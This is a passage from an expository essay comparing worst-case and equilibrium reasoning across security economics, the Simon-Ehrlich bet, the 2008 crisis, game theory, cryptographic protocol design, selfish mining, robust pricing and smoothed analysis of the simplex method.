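Defenders have budgets too. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, and *z* the extra spending. In one version of the model, spending reduces the probability of a breach to *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm then chooses *z* to minimise its total expected cost:

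*vL*/(*az* + 1) + *z*

Suppose *v* is 0.4, *L* is $1 million, *a* is 0.0001 and an attack is certain. Another dollar of spending is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The saving from the next dollar is *avL*/(*az* + 1)², which falls to one dollar when (*az* + 1)² = 40. That makes *az* + 1 about 6.32 and *z* about $53,000.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
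|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $10,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| $53,000 | 6.3% | $63,000 | $116,000 |
| $190,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $210,000 |
| $390,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $400,000 |

Reducing the chance of a breach to 1 per cent costs the firm as much, on average, as doing nothing. A worst-case designer would nevertheless reject the $53,000 plan, because the model allows for only one attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 6.3 per cent chance each time needs about 16 tries on average to get in.

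For the two families of formula that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spend is never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss without protection. Here it is 13 per cent. The 37 per cent limit can fail for other formulas, although people sometimes treat it as a general rule. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases within the original assumptions where the best spend approaches 50 per cent, and he got close to 100 per cent by relaxing one mathematical condition. He also saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes how spending reduces real vulnerabilities.

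The model holds the attackers' behaviour fixed, so it gives one firm's best response rather than an equilibrium. Suppose attackers can see how well the firm is protected, and that an attack costs them $30,000 and brings in $400,000 if it works. They will attack only if their chance of success is above 7.5 per cent. The firm can push the chance below that and expect no attacks at all by spending slightly more than $43,000, instead of bearing a total cost of $116,000. But if new tools reduce the cost of an attack to $20,000, the break-even chance falls to 5 per cent, and the firm is a target again until it has spent $70,000. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, which models defenders and attackers who respond to each other, raises the possibility that letting some attacks succeed is rational, because a defender who guards against everything in advance will overspend.

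An economist who forecasts how much a firm will spend may still think the amount is too low. If a breach would cost the firm's customers another $1 million that the firm never has to repay, spending about $79,000 would be best for everyone together, but the firm will choose $53,000 because that is best for itself. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later account of the model, adds such costs to the calculation.

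Gordon and Loeb also say that their model is not meant for catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets. The formula treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 million, and they think no decision-maker would be indifferent to risk when the loss is that large.

### Claims that no observation can refute

A designer who thinks a 6 per cent chance of a breach is too high can always ask for more protection. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could show her that she had asked for too much. If she says that someone will guess a six-letter password, a theft would prove her right, but however many years pass without one, it could still happen later. Herley reports that he has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which by his own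 argument doesn't refute her claim.

The same problem affects any claim that a precaution is necessary. To refute it, someone would have to observe that a system without the precaution will never fail, which is impossible. A claim that a precaution is sufficient is easier to test, since one successful attack refutes it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through such counterexamples. But Herley points out that attacks add precautions to the list and no observation removes them.

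Herley thinks this is how password advice became impossible to follow. Someone with 100 accounts who gives each its own random 40-bit password has to memorise 4,525 random bits, about as much as 1,362 digits of pi. The passwords make up 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which account each belongs to takes the other 525. Herley looked for evidence that people who follow the usual rules about length, special characters and regular changes are harmed less, and found none. Experts can't easily say which rules to drop, either. He cites a survey in which 231 of them disagreed greatly about which advice matters most.

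A security engineer could reply that she is describing what an attacker could do, not predicting that anyone will do it. Such a claim is easier to prove. Researchers proved one in 2008 by forging an MD5 certificate. But until they succeeded, a sceptic could not have refuted the claim that someone would one day forge one.

Herley concedes that a precaution can be valuable even if nobody can see a difference in results. People on ships with lifeboats fare no better than people on ships without them until a ship sinks. He proposes stating the conditions under which a precaution should matter, then comparing results only under those conditions. This works for lifeboats because enough ships have sunk to make the comparison, but it helps less with a disaster that has never happened.

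Equilibrium forecasts can have the same defect. "Prices will come back down" is impossible to refute unless the forecaster adds a date.

### A forecast with a date

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet on the price of raw materials over ten years, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren believed that a growing population was using up the world's resources. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet on $1,000 worth in total. Simon would pay them the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and they would pay him if the metals cost less.

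Simon's argument follows the steps of an equilibrium analysis. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and a mining company's best response is to look for more of it. Manufacturers use less or switch to something else, and scrap dealers collect what they used to ignore. These responses bring the price down again. Multiplying today's consumption per person by tomorrow's population leaves them out.

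Simon won. By 1990 the world had 800 million more people and all five metals were cheaper, according to Marketplace (2025). Pooley and Tupy (2020) report in *Luck or insight?* that the real price of the whole basket fell by 36 per cent. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to advances in technology, which fits Simon's account.

But Simon might easily have lost if the bet had started in another year. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, tracked the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* gives their figure as 61.2 per cent of 98 ten-year periods. Those periods overlap and contain only about ten separate decades, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data also checked the record decade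 by decade and found big swings in both directions, according to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*.

One win was therefore modest evidence for Simon's theory. Suppose the theory gave him an 80 per cent chance of winning. Somebody who knew only the price history would have given him about 39 per cent, based on Kiel and colleagues' figures. His win was then about twice as likely if the theory was right, so even odds on the theory should become two to one in its favour.

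Opening a mine, one of the responses Simon relied on, also often takes longer than the bet's ten years. A boom in demand can keep prices high in the meantime without showing that the theory is wrong. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects instead that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others. If everything became scarcer together, metal prices might hardly move, so Simon could have won the bet even if Ehrlich was right about the planet.

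*Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, which is a bet that a price will fall. Simon could win at most $1,000, and only if the metals became worthless, but his potential loss was unlimited. Anyone following maximin would have declined, since declining cost nothing. Simon always admitted that he might lose and evidently thought the odds were good enough.

### The crisis of 2008

In the years before 2008, American lenders sold many of their mortgages to banks, which bundled them into securities to sell to investors. The equilibrium argument for the safety of this system was that lenders who made bad loans would lose money, investors would refuse to buy bad securities, and shareholders would stop a bank from gambling with their capital. In October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, told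 a congressional committee that he had counted on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders and was shocked that it had not.

*The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (Colander et al., 2009) blamed the way economists built their models. Standard models assumed that the economy was basically stable and left equilibrium only temporarily. Many represented all households as a single typical one, so they could not show some households defaulting on others or panicking because others were panicking. The paper also criticized economists who knew that the mathematical precision of financial models hid fragile assumptions but gave the public little warning.

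The mortgage securities show how a risk can be missing from the data. A hypothetical bond is backed by 100 mortgages and loses money only if at least 13 of them default. In the years on record, house prices rose and 3 per cent of borrowers defaulted each year. If defaults are independent, the chance of 13 or more in a year is about one in 100,000. But if house prices fall across the whole country in one year out of 20, and each borrower then has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, the bond is almost certain to lose money in such a year. The true risk is therefore about one in 20, which nobody could have estimated from the records because they contain no such year.

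Colander and his co-authors also faulted each bank's risk model for taking the behaviour of other banks as given. Selling a risky asset when its price begins to fall is sensible for one bank, but when every bank follows the same model, they all sell at once and the fall becomes a crash. An economist would normally check for this, since each bank's best response depends on what the others do. In this respect the risk managers had done too little equilibrium analysis.

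Knowing everyone's incentives doesn't always produce a forecast, because some situations have several equilibria. Imagine 100 people who have each deposited £100 in a bank. The bank has lent out all the money for a year at 5 per cent, and if it has to sell the loans in a hurry it gets only 60p in the pound. If everyone waits, each depositor gets £105. If everyone demands their money today, the bank can pay only 60 of them. Each depositor does best by doing what the others do, so both outcomes are equilibria, and an economist who knows every depositor's incentives still can't say which will happen.

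A depositor's best choice can switch suddenly from waiting to withdrawing. If six depositors withdraw early, those who wait still get slightly more than £100 each. If seven do, they get slightly less, and everyone who works this out should join the queue. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a well-known model of such runs in 1983, so economists had the theory they needed to think about panics. Colander and his co-authors were objecting mainly that most of the profession relied on models that left it out.

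Recovery can also be slow. Unemployment in the United States rose from 5 per cent at the end of 2007 to 10 per cent in October 2009 and did not return to 5 per cent until the autumn of 2015. An economist who forecast in 2007 that it would settle at around 5 per cent would eventually have been right, but the forecast would have been little use to anyone who lost a job in the meantime.

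## Why the two methods agree in pure conflict and part when interests overlap

A depositor in the imaginary bank who judged by the worst case would withdraw her money at once, although all the depositors waiting is also an equilibrium and is better for everyone. The two methods differ here because the depositors' interests overlap. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the safest strategy is also the equilibrium strategy.

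### Pure conflict

Suppose a thief plans to rob one of a security firm's two depots, and the firm has one guard. The table gives the thief's takings, which are also the firm's losses.

| | Guard in the north | Guard in the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief robs the north** | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| **Thief robs the south** | £4,000 | £1,000 |

If the thief has to pick a depot outright, the most he can guarantee himself is £2,000, by robbing the north. The firm can limit its loss to £3,000 by guarding the south. But these choices are not stable. With the guard in the south, the thief goes north, so the guard should move north too. The thief should then go south, and the guard should follow him there.

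Both sides do better by choosing at random. If the thief robs the north depot with probability three quarters, he averages £2,500 wherever the guard stands. If the firm tosses a coin to place the guard, it loses £2,500 on average whichever depot the thief picks. The values match an example in *Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games and Mixed Strategies*, though the depots are invented.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap always closes like this when two players with opposed interests each have finitely many actions and may choose between them at random. Let *p* be the thief's odds, *q* the firm's odds, and *U*(*p*, *q*) the thief's average takings. The minimax theorem states that

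max over *p* of [min over *q* of *U*(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *U*(*p*, *q*)]

The left side is the most the thief can guarantee himself, and the right side is the least the firm can hold him to. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax principle* calls the number they share the value of the game.

The two safe strategies form an equilibrium, because the thief can't average more than £2,500 against the firm's coin and the firm can't average a smaller loss against the thief's safe mix. Conversely, any equilibrium strategy for the thief is safe. He must average exactly £2,500 in equilibrium, since if he averaged less he would switch to his safe mix, and if he averaged more the firm would switch to its coin. The firm is already minimizing its loss, which in a zero-sum game also minimizes his gain, so no other response by the firm could hold him below £2,500. This argument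 requires an opponent who gains when the thief loses, so it doesn't support maximin when the uncertainty is about something like the weather.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so the thief may still come away with £1,000 on a single night. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, accepted the minimax solution for zero-sum games written as a table, but gave examples that they thought cast doubt on it for games played in stages. A plan that is safest before play begins may not be safest partway through.

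### A designer against an attacker

The security firm would lose nothing by announcing that it tosses a coin, as long as the thief can't see how the coin lands. Kerckhoffs similarly told cipher designers to assume that the enemy has everything except the key.

*Rational Protocol Design*, a 2013 paper by Garay, Katz and colleagues, models cryptography as a game between a designer and an attacker. The designer publishes a protocol, then the attacker reads it and picks the attack that gains him the most. They assume that the designer loses whatever the attacker gains, so she wants the protocol under which his best attack gains him the least. They prove that, apart from negligible differences, a protocol is best in this sense exactly when choosing it is the designer's part of an equilibrium. A cryptographer who wants the best worst case and an economist who wants the equilibrium would therefore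 choose the same protocol.

The new assumption is that the attacker has to pay for each participant he corrupts. Suppose eleven firms want to compute a joint statistic from their salaries without revealing them to each other, and an attacker can bribe some of the firms. For some calculations, no protocol can both be fully secure against six corrupt participants out of eleven and keep the inputs private from five. A designer who has to allow for an attacker with unlimited bribes can't meet both requirements for those calculations.

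Now suppose that bribing a firm costs £10,000 and the salaries are worth £45,000 to the attacker. Garay and colleagues describe a protocol that is fully secure while most firms are honest and still gives the right answer when most are corrupt. To learn the salaries, the attacker would have to bribe six firms for £60,000, so he doesn't try. But if the salaries are worth more than £60,000 to him and a wrong answer more than £50,000, there are again calculations that no protocol can protect.

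Even then, the designer can limit the attacker's profit. With two participants, Garay and colleagues' protocol computes the answer, splits it into two pieces that reveal nothing separately, and picks at random who puts them together first. A corrupt participant who sees the answer first can walk away and leave the other without it, but half the time the honest participant sees it first. If the two kinds of breach are worth £50,000 and £30,000 and a bribe costs £10,000, the attacker averages at most £15,000 (half of £30,000) less the bribe, or £5,000. For some calculations, no protocol can reduce the attacker's average profit below this limit.

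Most of these results assume only limits on the attacker's costs and gains, but those limits have to be accurate. A competitor who would pay £80,000 for the salaries would bribe the six firms. If all eleven run the same faulty software, breaking into six may cost little more than breaking into one.

The zero-sum assumption matters too. Under one protocol, a thief might make £5,000 from data whose loss costs the firms £1 million. Under another, he might make £10,000 from an attack that costs them £20,000. A designer who ranked protocols by the thief's profit would prefer the first. Garay and colleagues left games that are not zero-sum to future work. According to *SoK*, Azouvi and Hicks's (2019) survey of game theory and cryptocurrency security, later researchers extended the model in this direction for Bitcoin.

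### The stag hunt

The stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau, is a simple game in which the players' interests overlap. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Either can play safe by hunting hares, which are worth 3 whatever the other does.

Maximin recommends hunting hares, because a hunter then gets at least 3, while going after the stag could leave him with 0. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares together are both equilibria, since neither hunter gains by changing alone, but both do better with the stag. A hunter who follows maximin gives up this better, stable result to guard against a partner who could hurt him only by hurting himself. A bargain with a misaligned AI would likewise depend on some result that both sides prefer.

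As with the bank run, the hunters can't work out which result to expect from equilibrium reasoning alone. If one hunter plays his part in the good equilibrium and the other plays hers in the bad one, he gets 0, which is less than he would get in either equilibrium. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

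Hunting the stag makes sense if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to turn up, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. Cooperation can therefore survive a fair number of mistakes. Katz calls an equilibrium stable with respect to trembles if each player's choice is still best when the others have a small chance of doing something else. The generous equilibrium in his own game, where both players got 10, fails this test because any chance that the other player will be guarded makes it better to be guarded too.

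Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. If eleven hunters must all turn up, each has to believe that the other ten will. If those ten decide independently, each must be about 97 per cent likely to turn up for the chance that they all do to reach three quarters. With a hundred hunters, or a hundred depositors, the cautious choice starts to look sensible.

### Where the equilibrium is the riskier choice

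In the stag hunt, caution costs something. There are also games where it seems to cost nothing, such as this one (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to mix half and half, and each then averages 3. But if the row player mixes evenly and the column player always chooses right, the row player's average falls to (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If she instead chooses top with probability 3/4, she averages 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 against left and 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 against right. This maximin strategy therefore guarantees her an average of 3 whatever the column player does, which her equilibrium strategy does not.

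The row player's equilibrium mix doesn't protect her because, like the bank's rate of investigating refund claims, it depends on what makes the other player indifferent, not on her own payoffs. In a zero-sum game, a mix that makes him indifferent also gives her the same payoff whatever he chooses, which is why the thief was safe. In this game, her payoff still depends on his choice, and he could choose right every time because he gets 3 either way.

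The economist John Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable" and thought it rational to play maximin in them. Ismail (2014) reports in *Maximin equilibrium* that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, though maximin seemed preferable to them. Such games are not especially rare. Pruzhansky (2013) cites a result in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* that, under fairly general conditions, maximin can guarantee as much as an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

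But two maximin players are not in equilibrium here. If the column player learns that the row player will choose top three times in four, he can choose left every time and average 4.5. She still averages 3, but if she notices that he always chooses left, she will want to switch to bottom and get 6.

Ismail also shows how easily the case for maximin can collapse. Suppose each player gets a third option, which pays whoever uses it 0 and costs an opponent who didn't use it a penny. If the players are using the old equilibrium, neither wants the new option, because it would mean giving up an average of 3. Yet it becomes the maximin choice, since it guarantees 0 and every other choice risks losing a penny. The players' guarantee drops from 3 to 0 because of a threat that nobody would want to carry out. (Both players using the new option is also an equilibrium, so equilibrium reasoning doesn't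 entirely escape the problem.)

Two cautious players can even do better than two equilibrium players. Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, a post to a decision theory forum, gives this symmetric game, shown here with one player's payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **Plays B** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **Plays C** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time, and averages 5.75. The maximin strategy is to choose B five times in eight and C three times in eight. It guarantees only 5.5, but two players who use it average 6.125, because neither is trying to hurt the other. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player averages 5.75 and the equilibrium player averages 5.625.

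Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, use examples like this to challenge Milton Friedman's argument that competition weeds out firms that don't act as if they were maximising profits. In a population of maximin players and equilibrium players, the maximin players would do at least as well as the others against either type. The paper also proves that if one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, there are games in which two maximin players do better than they would in any equilibrium, and still do after small changes to the payoffs.

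This comparison leaves out a third type of player, who works out what her opponent is doing and responds to it. In Seven's game, someone who knows she faces a maximin player can choose B every time and average 7.625, while the maximin player gets 6.5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give another example where maximin holds up against such players too, but they don't claim it always does. They also point out that a maximin player needs to know only her own payoffs, whereas an equilibrium player must also know the other side's.

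### Honest majorities and selfish miners

In security, the opponent's payoffs are often hard to know, which leaves gaps in both worst-case and equilibrium proofs. A proof of security against malicious attackers typically doesn't show whether everyone else would want to follow the rules.

In Bitcoin, for example, people called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared chain and collects a reward. If two versions of the chain exist, miners are supposed to work on the longer one. The usual security argument assumes that honest miners control more than half of the computing power.

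In 2013 Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that a group of miners can earn more by cheating even when most miners are honest, a strategy that became known as selfish mining. When the group finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts on the next one, while everyone else wastes effort on the old puzzle. If the group gets two blocks ahead, it waits until the others have nearly caught up, then publishes its longer chain, and the network discards the others' blocks. The group sometimes loses blocks too, but the others lose more. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, a group with 40 per cent of the computing power would get about 48 per cent of the surviving blocks, even if it lost every tie. Under the same conditions, any group with more than a third of the power would earn more by selfish mining than by mining honestly.

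Honest miners still had the other 60 per cent, so the proof's assumption held and its conclusion may well be true. The proof didn't show that honest miners would get a fair share of the rewards. But if the selfish group earns more for the same work, honest miners have a reason to join it, and once enough of them do, honest miners are no longer the majority. There is little evidence that Bitcoin's large mining groups have behaved this way for long. A miner with a warehouse of specialised machines probably wouldn't want to frighten people away from the currency, and the formula doesn't account for that.

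Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, distinguish two kinds of assumption. Some are about the state of the world, such as that large numbers are hard to factor, and don't depend on people's incentives. Others are about behaviour, such as that most participants are honest. An economist analysing a game that uses the system can't take this second kind for granted, because equilibrium reasoning is itself a way of predicting behaviour.

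Their example is a miner who earns a large reward for finishing a task quickly and a small one for finishing it slowly. The blockchain records how long he took. Suppose the rewards are £100 and £30, and that working quickly costs him £80 while working slowly costs nothing. If the recorded times are accurate, he works slowly, because he makes £30 that way and only £20 by working quickly. But on some blockchains miners can alter the recorded times, so he can work slowly and claim the £100.

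An equilibrium proof can fail in the opposite way. Even if Bitcoin's rewards were redesigned so that every miner earned most by following the rules, they wouldn't deter someone who doesn't care about mining rewards. Azouvi and Hicks put the cost of controlling half of Bitcoin's computing power for an hour at about $670,000 in May 2019. Someone who stood to make $10 million from a fall in Bitcoin's price might have thought that cheap. Economists could call him rational once they knew about his bet, but the proof would not have accounted for it. A proof against malicious attackers holds whatever his motive, as long as he has only the powers assumed in the proof.

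Designers can also misjudge the payoffs of ordinary people. Azouvi and Hicks cite a study of a nursery that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and came even later. They kept doing so after the nursery dropped the fine.

### Tiny chances of huge prizes

Combining the two kinds of proof causes a more technical problem. Cryptographers ignore attacks with a negligible chance of success, but an economist calculating expected value multiplies even a negligible chance by the size of the prize.

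Psomas and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders submit encrypted bids, and the auctioneer shuffles them and publicly opens only the one that sets the price. Normally, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose, though, that each bidder also gets a large reward for finding out who values the item most. If one bidder values it at £100 and her strongest rival values it at £150, she could bid far more than £150. She would win, pay £150 and lose £50, but the opened bid would be that rival's. If she could also undo the encrypted shuffle, she would know whose bid it was.

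With a one-in-a-trillion chance of undoing the shuffle, the plan pays only if the reward is more than £50 trillion, which no real auction offers. In the mathematics, though, the reward can grow as the keys get longer, and honest bidding is then no longer an equilibrium, even though the encryption is as secure as anyone could require.

Psomas and colleagues propose a different standard, the pseudo-Nash equilibrium. The player imagines playing the game *m* times with her current strategy and *m* times with an alternative, and compares the two averages. Her strategy passes if, for every alternative,

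Pr(the alternative's average is at least as high) − Pr(her strategy's average is at least as high) ≤ ε

where ε is a small allowance for error. In the full definition, *m* grows as a fixed power of the key length, and the allowance shrinks. A negligible chance is then so small that it will almost certainly never come up in *m* plays, so the absurd bid just looks like a way to lose £50. They prove that any equilibrium of a game with perfect encryption becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real encryption replaces it, as long as the encryption relies only on assumptions about the state of the world. Selfish mining is outside the theorem because it concerns an assumption about behaviour.

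The drawback is that the size of a very unlikely payoff no longer matters. Psomas and colleagues compare a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and one that pays 2²ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ, where *k* is the key length. When *k* is 40, the second gamble pays about 10²⁴ with a chance of roughly one in a trillion, so it is worth about a trillion on average, while the first is worth 1. The pseudo-Nash rule still ranks the first gamble higher, because the chance of winning the big prize even once in 1,600 plays is about one in 700 million.

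The same arithmetic applies to losses. If the 10²⁴ were a loss that someone could prevent by paying £1 each time, the rule would treat the payment as a waste. But the rule ignores only events whose probability is negligible in the cryptographer's sense. Psomas and colleagues prove that pseudo-Nash and Nash equilibria are the same in an ordinary game with fixed payoffs, because the imagined number of plays grows without limit and a one-in-a-million flood eventually happens. Ignoring negligible events suits encryption, where a designer worried about someone guessing the key can halve the chance by adding one bit.

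## Standards between the worst case and the average

Anyone who plans for the worst has to decide how to measure a bad result. The obvious measure is how much she ends up with. She could also measure how far she fell short of what she might have had, either as a sum of money or as a proportion. Each measure has its own worst case, and the plans that guard against those worst cases can be very different.

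### Three ways to price for an unknown buyer

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares these measures using the example of a seller with one item and one possible buyer. The seller knows only that the item is worth between £1 and £100 to the buyer. She names a price, which she may pick at random, and he buys if the item is worth at least that much to him.

A seller who knows only that a buyer will pay at least £1 gets the highest guaranteed revenue by charging £1. The buyer will certainly accept that price, and any chance of charging more risks losing a buyer who would pay only £1. But if the buyer would have paid £100, the seller collects 1 per cent of that amount.

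She might instead want to guarantee herself the largest possible share of what she could have earned if she had known his value. She then charges £1 with probability 0.178 and spreads the rest of the probability over higher prices, with a density of 0.178 divided by the price. On average, a buyer with value *v* brings in 0.178 + 0.178(*v* − 1) = 0.178*v*, or about 18 per cent of his value, whatever it is.

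Her third option is to minimise her largest regret, the gap between what she earned and what she could have earned. She picks a price at random between £37 and £100, again favouring lower prices. A buyer with a value of £20 never buys, so her regret is £20. A buyer with a value of £50 brings in about £13 on average, so her regret is about £37, which is the most it can be. The best fixed price is £50, but its maximum regret is £50, since the buyer might be willing to pay £100 or only £49.99.

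| Pricing rule | Lowest average revenue | Lowest share of what was attainable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minimum revenue | £1 | 1% | £99 |
| Best minimum share | £0.18 | 18% | £82 |
| Smallest maximum regret | £0 | 0% | £37 |

The possibility of a £1 buyer determines the first rule, because he is the one who could leave her with least. Regret depends on the rich buyers, and the seller gives up on everyone below £37 because losing such a buyer costs her less than £37. The share rule gives every buyer the same weight. In symbols, let *M*(*F*) be the average revenue of pricing rule *M* when the buyer's value follows distribution *F*, and let *B*(*F*) be the best revenue available to a seller who knows *F*. The three criteria are then

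minimum revenue: max over *M* of [min over *F* of *M*(*F*)]

share: max over *M* of [min over *F* of *M*(*F*)/*B*(*F*)]

regret: min over *M* of [max over *F* of (*B*(*F*) − *M*(*F*))]

Hartline, a computer scientist, explains that his field prefers the share because programmers reuse the same software at scales they can't foresee. If buyers' values can be arbitrarily close to zero, nobody can guarantee any particular revenue, and if they have no upper limit, nobody can limit regret. With one buyer, the guaranteed share also shrinks as the range of possible values widens, and is about 7 per cent if his value could be anything from £1 to £1 million. Competition between buyers can raise it. Under standard conditions, an auction in which the highest of *n* similar bidders pays the second-highest bid earns at least 1 − 1/*n* of the best possible revenue, or 90 per cent with ten bidders.

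Economists more often use minimum revenue or regret. They usually object that the share depends on where one puts zero. Suppose the seller also receives £50 whatever happens. Charging £1 now guarantees her £51 out of a possible £150, or 34 per cent instead of 1 per cent, although nobody has any reason to behave differently. The extra £50 doesn't change which price gives the best minimum revenue or the smallest regret. Hartline answers that zero has a natural meaning in a sale, since it is what the seller gets if nothing happens. That is reasonable, but not every problem has a natural zero. If two patients in 1,000 die under a treatment instead of one, the number of deaths doubles but the number of survivors falls by only about 0.1 per cent.

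An auction that guarantees 63 per cent of the best possible result can also look worse than it is. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019) point out that the best possible result is often unattainable in practice. The ideal auction for 20 different items, for example, would require each bidder to value about a million combinations. They add that an auction with a 50 per cent guarantee might well achieve 90 per cent in typical conditions, so the guarantee is not a forecast.

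### A slow method that is fast in practice

Computer scientists looked for a standard between the worst case and the average for a more practical reason. One of their most useful methods worked well in practice despite doing very badly in the worst case, and nobody could explain why.

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947, while working for the US Air Force, to find the best way to divide limited resources. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a furniture company that makes *a* armoires, *b* beds and *c* chairs a month, with profits in proportion to 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. It can make at most 50 items, including at most 20 armoires and 24 chairs. The possible plans form a solid with flat faces, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a better one until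 no better move is left. Here it can start at the corner where the company makes nothing, move to 20 armoires (a profit of 60), then add 30 beds (raising the profit to 120) and stop.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a squashed cube on which a standard version of the simplex method visits every corner. A cube in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners, so a computer making a million moves a second would take about 36 years to visit them all. On real problems, though, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. The ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 never takes exponential time, has been too slow in practice to compete, so a company that chose its software by the worst case would have picked the slower method.

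Averaging over random problems gives the simplex method a better mark, but real problems don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, quote a warning by the mathematician Alan Edelman that it is a mistake to think of a random matrix as a "typical" one. Their alternative lets an adversary choose any problem he likes, then changes its numbers slightly at random before the computer sees it. Let *T*(*x*) be the time taken on problem *x*, let *g* be random noise, and let σ be the size of the noise relative to the numbers in the problem. The three standards are

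worst case: max over *x* of *T*(*x*)

average case: the average of *T*(*x*) over random *x*

smoothed: max over *x* of [the average of *T*(*x* + σ*g*) over the noise]

The third standard is nearly the same as the first when σ is close to zero, and it becomes an average case when σ is so large that the noise outweighs the original problem.

A hypothetical program takes a number between 0 and 1 and finishes in a second, unless the number falls in a band one billionth wide, where it takes a million seconds. The adversary picks a number in the middle of the band, but the noise then moves it by up to 0.001 in either direction. The number stays in the band about once in two million tries, so the smoothed time, which is the average over the noise, is about a second and a half. If the band were a hundredth wide, the noise couldn't move the number out of it, and the smoothed time would still be a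 million seconds. Smoothing therefore discounts bad cases that depend on exact numbers.

Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ. The powers were so large that halving the noise multiplied their bound by 2³⁰, about a billion. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced that factor to about 1.4 and showed that no version of the method could lower it much further. Heiko Röglin, a computer scientist who works on such problems, told Quanta Magazine that this was the first really convincing explanation of the method's speed.

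But in the same month as the magazine's article, Bach, Huiberts and two co-authors criticised smoothed analysis as a description of reality in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025). They note that in most real problems fewer than one number in a thousand is non-zero, whereas the noise makes every number non-zero. Adding noise only to the non-zero numbers still leaves a common version of the method exponentially slow on Klee and Minty's cube. The noise can also invalidate the solution to a real problem. In one well-known industrial example, random changes of 0.1 per cent to some of the numbers make the original solution break one of the constraints by an average of 150 per cent. Bach and colleagues prefer to base their assumptions on software manuals, source code and interviews with developers, and they prove that the method is fast under those assumptions too.

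Smoothed analysis adds noise after the adversary has chosen an input, and this order matters most for security. An attacker who sends an exact string of bytes over a network faces no such noise, so smoothed analysis doesn't answer Coral's argument about rare harmful inputs.

### Averages over more than one set of probabilities

Economists developed their own compromise by starting from the average, or expected value. Calculating it requires a probability for every possible outcome, and people often don't have all of these probabilities.

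*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you guess the colour of the ball you draw. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because someone who thinks it is below 50 per cent should prefer to bet on red there.

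Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person has a set *C* of probability distributions in mind and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst:

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of *E*ₚ[*u*(*f*)]

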